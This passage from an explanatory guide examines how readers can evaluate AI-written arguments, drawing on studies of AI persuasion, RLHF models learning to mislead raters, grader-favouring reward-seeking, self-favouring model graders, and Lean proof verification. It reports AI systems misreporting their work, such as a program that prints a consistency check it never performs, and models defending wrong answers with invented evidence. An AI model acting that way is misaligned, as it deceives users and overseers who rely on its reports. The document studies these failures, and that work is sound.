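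In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

A later experiment with 843 people also tested whether money would make them more careful. Some earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining. These are the shares of questions that people declined, got right and got wrong:

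| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The share of right answers fell from about 28% to 11%, so some people must have accepted the AI's wrong answer to questions they would have got right without it. If people had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share would not have fallen.

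Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that. The researchers themselves found that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect good advice. If the participants made a mistake, it was to trust the models' good general record on an unusual kind of question.

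The experiments also didn't vary fluency. They compared having an AI's answer with having no advice, and a note from a stranger might have had some of the same effect. In the last experiment, the AI's answers appeared without people asking for them, and when no money was at stake, people declined 1% of questions, compared with 35% without the AI. The model had instructions to answer briefly, so these results concern factual answers rather than arguments.

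### Arguing for either side

If people respond to the quality of an argument, it should be harder for a model to persuade them of something false than of something true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

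The participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. It changed by these average amounts:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
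| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

For both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the two effects were about the same size. People's impressions of the arguments didn't help them either. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the arguments for the conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against at 3.84, although the model made false claims more than twice as often when arguing for a theory. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one was also challenging their judgment.

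The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by supplying many apparent facts. In the experiments with GPT-4o, each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory, and few people would look up 12 claims during a chat. A long list of supporting facts is not in itself a sign of a good argument. As Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* explains, a chatbot that has to supply many facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones.

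Accurate claims can mislead people too. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 10.7 points with the unguarded GPT-4o and by 11.5 with the standard version. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. The 90% argument can mislead the patient in the same way, even if he looks up the detection rate and finds it correct.

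Other results are more encouraging:

- **Large changes of mind.** In the first experiment, arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.
- **Corrections.** After the unguarded model had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.
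- **Accuracy instructions.** Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but it remained about as good at arguing against them.

The correction was itself a conversation with a fluent model, so its effect may partly show that people follow whatever they read last. But they didn't always do so, because in the fourth experiment people also received corrections after conversations in which models had argued against a theory, and those conversations kept their effect.

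The accuracy instructions worked partly because GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard version's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, even when the researchers gave it permission to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

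People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion of people who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Models that argued for a theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care because sharing false content can damage their reputation.

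These experiments are the best evidence here about arguments, but they tested models instructed to persuade undecided people. A model that misreads a patient's test result has no such instruction. The patient is still in a similar position, because he sees a fluent case for one side and can't easily tell what it leaves out.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training a model on people's ratings can make it more convincing, even if no one instructs it to be, because raters who can't check the replies may prefer whichever one convinces them.

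Suppose raters approve all of a model's correct answers and also a share *m* of its wrong ones, because they miss the errors. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, then

$$\text{approval rate} = a + (1-a)\,m$$

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve all of these and half of the wrong ones, its approval rate is 80%. Training could raise this rate to 90% by making 80% of the answers correct, or by making the wrong answers so convincing that raters approve three-quarters of them. Before training, 75% of the approved answers were correct. That share rises to 89% in the first case but falls to 67% in the second, making a rater's approval weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

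Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something close to the second case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's programs and its answers to questions about long passages. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model convinced people more often but did no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by about 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented evidence and subtly fallacious arguments.

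More recent work suggests that training can also make a model favor its grader over its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. The experiment didn't measure how convincing the models were, but if a grader preferred confident explanations, a model like this might give one even to a patient who needed a cautious explanation.

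A program that checks only final answers ignores the wording of an explanation, but it does nothing to stop a model from learning to write explanations that are more convincing than they are sound.

### Getting readers to check

Marcoccia and colleagues found that having money at stake helped a little. In the experiment with 843 people, those with money at stake asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and got more answers right. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, far fewer than people without the AI did.

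The payments may have done so little because people felt sure of their answers. For someone who has a chance *p* of being right, the expected gain from answering, in cents, is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Answering is therefore worthwhile if *p* is above one half. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both AI advice and money at stake gave an average rating of 73.5 out of 100. If they meant this as a 73.5% chance, they could expect to gain about 5 cents per answer. In the experiment with 843 people, those with both AI advice and money at stake lost an average of 6 cents per question. A reward for accuracy encourages people to act on their doubts, but the AI's advice seems to have removed many of them. The patient has far more than ten cents at stake, but that won't make him check a figure he already feels sure of.

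Liao and Sundar tested tools for checking answers on four groups. One group saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for one and compulsory for the other. The fourth group had no tool. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. People who choose to check may be more skeptical to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else can exaggerate the tool's effect. A compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in the group has to click it.

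Yazan and colleagues found that people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked its answers, but others never did, so the tools couldn't help them. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though they may also have been more careful in other ways.

Asking people to give reasons had a clearer effect. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal for analyzing data, and GPT-4.1 gave eight suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions were deliberately bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an invalid inference from possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure.

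One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The students who only clicked accepted 65% of the bad suggestions, compared with 41% for those who gave reasons. Giving reasons didn't make students reject more of the good suggestions. Those who gave reasons accepted 86% of them, compared with 81% for those who only clicked.

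Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help by itself. About 31% of the students who only clicked accepted all eight, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept everything at once. Of the students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, often with uninformative comments such as "it's reasonable". Writing reasons also took longer, and being asked for them may have made students suspect that something was wrong, so Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the writing, the extra time or the suspicion made the difference. Half the suggestions were bad, a much larger share than students would normally see, so the acceptance rates don't measure how often students accept bad advice in everyday use.

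The suggestion with the invalid inference is the closest to the patient's case. Most of the students who rejected it and gave reasons had found the logical mistake. Students did less well with the invented theory. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem, while 24 objected that it contradicted or was irrelevant to their proposal. Many of them made the right decision for a poor reason, like the nurse who doubts the 90% figure because they dislike computers.

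Writing down a reason makes people use what they know, but it doesn't give them facts they lack. The patient might find the gap in the 90% argument by trying to write down why its conclusion follows, but he would still have to look up how common the disease is.

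## Checking the argument: readers, other models and proof checkers

The patient can find the gap in the 90% argument with a pen, some paper and a place to look up two figures. The same five steps work on most arguments of a page or two:

1. Write out the conclusion in one sentence that is precise enough to be false.
2. List the premises, including any that the argument needs but doesn't state.
3. Trace each premise to a source other than the model.
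4. For each step, look for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
5. Look for anything the argument leaves out that could change the answer.

### The five steps on the medical test

The model may have stated its conclusion as "you very likely have the disease" in one place and "90%" in another. The patient words it as "Someone like me who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease."

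The model gave one premise, that the test detects 90% of the people who have the disease. Its conclusion is about people who test positive, so the argument also needs an unstated premise, that the share of ill people who test positive equals the share of people testing positive who are ill. Many readers will start to doubt the argument once they write this premise down.

**Sources.** The patient finds the 90% in the test's leaflet. If the model had cited a study instead, he would need to check that the study exists, that it contains the figure, and that the figure is a detection rate. It might instead be the test's "accuracy", which usually means the share of all results that are right. The unstated premise has no source, so he has to test it himself.

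**A case where the conclusion fails.** A town where nobody is ill already refutes the unstated premise. To find out how far wrong the 90% is for him, the patient looks up the two missing figures, the prevalence (1%) and the false-positive rate (9%), and imagines 10,000 people taking the test:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
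| Total | 981 | 9,019 | 10,000 |

The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 891} = \frac{90}{981} \approx 9\%$$

The model gave the share of ill people who test positive (top row, 90 of 100), but the patient needs the share of people testing positive who are ill (first column, 90 of 981). The two shares are equal only if as many people test positive as are ill, which with these error rates would happen if about 47% of the people tested had the disease. At a clinic like that, the model's answer would be right, but its argument would still be missing a premise.

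**What the argument left out.** The model left out how common the disease is and how often healthy people test positive. The patient can find out which figures deserve the most care by changing one at a time:

| Change | Chance of disease after a positive result |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| The test detects 100% of cases, not 90% | 10.1% |
| 4.5% of healthy people test positive, not 9% | 16.8% |
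| 2% of people tested are ill, not 1% | 16.9% |

The detection rate, the only figure the model gave, hardly matters. The patient would do better to check the other two figures and ask whether the 1% applies to people like him. If he took the test because he had symptoms, the true rate is probably higher.

The fourth step has a limit. A reader who finds no case where the conclusion fails may just not have thought of it.

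### Asking for something easy to check

A model can make its answers easier for readers to check. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that AI systems should support each answer with evidence that people can check without trusting the system. They demonstrate this with a user who asks Anthropic's Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime.

Claude says that the number, *N*, is prime, which is a bare assertion. It also writes a short program that tries every possible divisor up to about 21,781, but a skeptic would then have to trust the program. When the user presses further, Claude produces a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of *N* − 1 (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and another number, *a* = 46,305,020. The skeptic first confirms that *a* raised to the power *N* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. The skeptic then divides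 *N* − 1 by each of its four distinct prime factors, raises *a* to each of the resulting powers, and confirms that none of these leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. A theorem guarantees that any number that passes these tests is prime. The skeptic does five calculations instead of thousands of divisions, and doesn't need to know how Claude found the certificate.

Few arguments have a certificate that good, but a reader can often ask for a weaker one. For a claim about a document, that might be the exact sentence and its page number. For the medical test, it is the table of 10,000 people.

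When an argument is too long or too technical for its reader, someone or something else has to check it. The main options differ in what their approval is worth:

| Checker | What approval establishes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reader | Someone competent followed the argument and found no serious fault | Expert time, which grows with the argument's length | Misses errors, or misjudges how serious a gap is |
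| Another model | The model reported no serious fault | Little money or time | Approves bad arguments, and may share the first model's mistakes |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Translation into a formal language, and sometimes a lot of computing | The formal statement doesn't mean what people think it does, or, rarely, the checker has a bug |

### Expert readers

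In early 2025, the best models did about as well as top students in mathematics competitions that require only numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested full proofs instead, giving 11 reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each solution out of 7. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven averaged 2 or less.

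Students in the olympiad usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their answers as solutions. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. The experts also recorded the first mistake in each failed proof, which was most often faulty logic. o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". The words "clearly" and "trivially" in a model's argument therefore mark a good place for a reader to look for a case where the conclusion fails.

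Those scores are out of date. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 expert reviewers grade five systems on ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, and ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on the same model, solved nine. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the project's previous round got six or seven right. The October round also deducted marks for wrong answers, so a system scored better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one.

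The improvement doesn't extend to every model. One of the five systems used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, and every solution that system submitted contained major errors.

The reviewers judged citations and writing, which no proof checker tests. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and they disliked much of the writing. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

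Expert reading takes a lot of time, though. Thirty people working for two days spend 60 days of expert time on at most 50 solutions. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce, so writing a proof has become far cheaper than paying a person to check it.

Experts also disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, and two people graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their grades were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. Two careful readers will therefore usually agree on roughly how good a proof is, but one expert's view of how much a particular gap matters is less dependable.

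### Other models

A model can read in minutes what would take a person weeks, and it sometimes finds real faults. On November 20, 2026, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. About eight hours later, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

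When a model reports a specific problem in an argument, the report is useful even if the model is unreliable, because a reader can check the problem against the text. Approval doesn't give the reader a particular point to check, so its value depends on how often the model approves bad arguments.

In 2025, Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade model-written proofs for USAMO problems, giving them the grading scheme and a correct solution for each problem. Experts had given o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts' grades overall, but it favored proofs by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points.

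Newer graders are better, but people still check their work. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded solutions to the 2026 olympiad before the researchers reviewed every solution by hand. Small wording problems in the grading schemes had often caused errors in the jury's grading. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on the mistakes they had planted, and none agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

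Averaging several graders' scores can hide how much they differ. *MathNet* (2026) reports how four older models graded answers to 35 olympiad-level problems. They gave Claude Opus 4.5's answers an average of 46%, close to the human experts' 47%, but their individual scores ranged from 31% to 72%. They gave GPT-5's answers an average of 87%, ten points higher than the experts did.

The way a model is asked to check an argument affects how accurately it does so. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each grade was, with more attempts for the grades that seemed most promising. The grading error was 14% lower than with the best earlier method. A reader can do something similar by asking a model for the best case that an argument is wrong as well as the best case that it is right.

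### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which, unlike mathematical proofs, have no right answer that anyone can look up. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who said they were strongly confident.

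Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance. Other models scored near 50% although they were among the best at general tasks. Baig and colleagues warn that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which model is better.

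These results may understate what both people and models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Still, readers shouldn't give much weight to a model's verdict on a research plan or policy proposal.

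### Why a second model may miss the same mistake

Suppose each of two models misses 20 out of 100 faulty arguments. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will catch about 16 of the 20 that the first missed, and both will miss about 4. If they miss the same 20, the second model will catch none of them, and its approval adds nothing to the first model's.

Models can share blind spots for several reasons. Companies train them on much of the same text, so if many web pages confuse a test's detection rate with the chance of illness, two models can both learn the confusion. Models from one company may also have similar training, which could help explain why o4-mini favored OpenAI's proofs. An unclear instruction can also mislead a whole jury of models, as the olympiad grading schemes did.

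If the patient shows a second model the 90% argument and asks whether it is right, the model may make the same mistake. He can get more from it by giving it only the three figures. If it answers 9%, he knows that at least one of the models is wrong and can look for the step where their reasoning differs. He could also ask it to describe a town where the 90% argument would fail. Either way, he gets something he can check himself and doesn't have to decide which model to trust.

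### Proof checkers

A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of how plausible or well written it is. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use.

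The main obstacle used to be translating proofs into a formal language. According to Hales, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results.

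Someone who receives a formal proof from a model should take a few precautions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts at a proof from malicious ones that try to mislead, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. It recommends a series of checks:

- **List the axioms.** People writing a proof can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing part, and Lean will carry on as if the part were there. A command lists everything the proof assumes, which exposes any such gap and any invented axiom.
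- **Run the finished proof through the kernel again.** This catches code that added a theorem without having the kernel check it.
- **Compare the statements.** A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation from the rest of the computer and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

The kernel itself can have bugs. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, which Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running important proofs through several checkers written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. He adds that people worried in 2026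 that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of finding a real proof, but he hadn't seen an agent try this unless someone told it to.

### Whether the formal statement says what people mean

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his statement is false.

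In that example, Lean would at least reject any proof. The problem is worse when the formal statement is true but isn't the intended claim. Suppose a model formalizes the medical argument and defines "chance of illness" as the share of ill people who test positive. Lean will then accept a proof that the patient's chance of illness is 90%. Every step will be correct, but the definition will be wrong, and the patient is least likely to check that part.

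Even a correct formal statement may not be the one a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by its models. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

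Understanding the statement of a formally proved theorem can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. To know exactly what the proof establishes, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

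### A correct conclusion with a faulty text

A reader usually has an argument in ordinary prose, and may hear that a proof checker has confirmed it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why this can be misleading. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \ge -1$$

The proof factored the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². A reader can see that this is wrong by trying *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Bastounis and colleagues asked the chatbot to write "their" proof in Lean. It found the correct factors and returned a proof that Lean accepted, so the inequality is true, but the original written argument for it is still wrong.

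In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It released both a paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the two. In one step, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is proved in a different way. The researchers say the Lean proof can't show that the paper is right, though they don't say the paper is wrong.

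So a formal check can give someone an excellent reason to believe a conclusion without supporting the argument that persuaded them. That is enough for a reader who wants only the conclusion, but anyone who plans to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps still needs somebody to check the text.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because it had no written version. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial exceptions, lie on one particular line in the complex plane. The zeta function carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to the expected number. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have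 proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean containing the proof he had found with Claude. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct. They had gone through four questions that Buzzard had posed in his blog post eight days before the release:

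1. **Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The community put the statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
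4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports repeat checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 of the definitions and results behind them. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran that version through six checkers, and all six accepted it.

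Somebody had to read the statement, but not the 17 million lines. This was manageable because the statement is short, uses definitions that experts already trusted, and came from people who didn't write the proof. A model that writes both a statement and its proof can make the proof easier by changing the statement, as in the imaginary Lean version of the medical argument.

The checks established that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Anyone who believes the theorem today is relying on the checkers, much as most people who believed the four-color theorem were relying on a computer.

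### Ethics, policy and forecasting

Most arguments people get from models are not about mathematics. Suppose a model writes, "The test detects 90% of cases and early treatment saves lives, so the government should screen everyone." No proof checker can certify this argument, but most of the five steps still apply.

A reader can first check whether the argument leaves out relevant facts. Screening 10,000 people would find 90 of the 100 who are ill, but it would also tell 891 healthy people that they might be ill, which the model's argument omits. The argument also needs a premise about values to get from what screening does to what the government should do, perhaps that a government should offer any test that saves lives. The reader can test this premise with an imaginary case, such as a test that saves one life for every 50 healthy people it sends for dangerous surgery. Someone who wouldn't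 offer that test has to give up the premise or qualify it to account for harm. Such cases clarify what someone who accepts the argument is agreeing to, though they are less decisive than counterexamples in mathematics, because a person may prefer to keep the principle and accept the result.

A map of the arguments can help with longer disputes. Bowers and Ludäscher had an AI system extract the arguments from four legal briefs in a US Supreme Court case about whether someone who never intended to stay at a hotel could sue it over its website. From 164 pages, it produced 40 arguments, 52 links where one argument attacks another, and 40 where one supports another. When the user asked for evidence that one of the attacks was real, the system quoted a passage from each side's brief that the user could look up.

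The same example shows how easily a program can report a check it never made. The user asked for a program to confirm that the map was coherent. The program tests that every link connects two arguments that exist. It also prints "Temporal consistency verified", but no line of the code compares dates. The system then told the user that running the program confirmed the order of the arguments. A reader who can't follow code could ask what the program would print if one of the dates were wrong.

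Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, want people to be able to change such maps. In their example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a condition that the drug treats well. A doctor adds that this patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe. A separate program then applies fixed rules to work out which conclusions still stand, and the recommendation may change. The program can only work with the arguments on the map, so it can't account for the other condition unless someone adds it. Vasileiou and colleagues see the model's strength as collecting and organizing large amounts of material, and people's strength as judging what matters. They also raise the concern that correcting a map may take people longer than working the problem out themselves.

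Discussing an argument with someone who disagrees is an older way to check it. In the study of research proposals, researchers agreed 53% of the time before they discussed their scores. Among those who were strongly confident after a discussion, agreement was 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A discussion can correct misreadings, although people can still agree on a wrong judgment.

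Forecasts often contain the medical mistake in another form. A model might write, "Nine out of ten bills that became law had majority support in the polls, so this popular bill has a 90% chance of passing." The figure describes bills that passed, but the conclusion is about bills that are popular. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bills become law, and 45 of those 50 are popular. If 405 of the 950 bills that fail are also popular, then only 45 of the 450 popular bills pass, or 10%.

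Readers can eventually check a forecast if it gives a probability and a date. A common way to score it is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a bill doesn't pass by the date given, a 90% forecast that it would pass gets a penalty of 0.81, and a 10% forecast gets 0.01. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since unlikely things do happen, but scores from many forecasts are stronger evidence. Nobody can score "The bill has a real chance of passing", so a reader who gets that from a model should ask it for a number and a date.

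## Deciding how far to rely on the argument

Suppose the patient has a follow-up test next week and asks the model whether he must stop taking his allergy tablets first. The model writes a page arguing that he can keep taking them. He can't follow all of it, but a little arithmetic can help him decide whether to act on it. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named study, and an argument counts as right if its conclusion is true.

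### What fluency and checks add

The patient should start with how often this model is right on questions like his, which a reliabilist would also want to know. If it is right 80% of the time, 200 of every 1,000 such arguments are wrong.

A feature of an argument should raise a reader's confidence only if it is more common in right arguments than in wrong ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 arguments are right, and 98% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones read fluently. Then 784 right arguments and 190 wrong ones are fluent, so fluency raises the chance that an argument is right only from 80% to about 80.5%.

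A check can do much more. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong arguments and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. A second check of the same quality helps a lot if it is independent of the first, but adds nothing if it only repeats it:

| Arguments | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Fluent | 784 | 190 | 80.5% |
| Passed one check | 760 | 60 | 93% |
| Passed two independent checks | 722 | 18 | 98% |
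| Passed the same check twice | 760 | 60 | 93% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of right arguments that pass}}{\text{share of wrong arguments that pass}}$$

An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. Fluency multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, while the check multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. A checker that approves almost everything has a ratio close to 1, so its approval barely changes the odds.

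An argument that fails the check may still be right. The check rejects 40 right arguments along with 140 wrong ones, so about 22% of the arguments it rejects are right.

Tao and colleagues' experiment with data science students gives an idea of how much real checks can help. Students who only clicked accepted 81% of good suggestions and 65% of bad ones. At those rates, a reader's approval would raise the probability that an argument is good from 80% to about 83%. Students who also gave reasons accepted 86% of good suggestions and 41% of bad ones, which would raise the probability from 80% to about 89%. The rates might be different for other readers and other kinds of argument.

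### Whether a second check is independent

Two checks are independent if the second catches the same share of the wrong arguments that passed the first as it does of wrong arguments in general. Assuming independence is often too optimistic, because mistakes that get past one check tend to be hard to see. If the second check catches only 30% of the 60 wrong arguments that passed, 42 remain, and the patient's confidence rises from 93% to about 94.5% instead of 98%.

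Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people, then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

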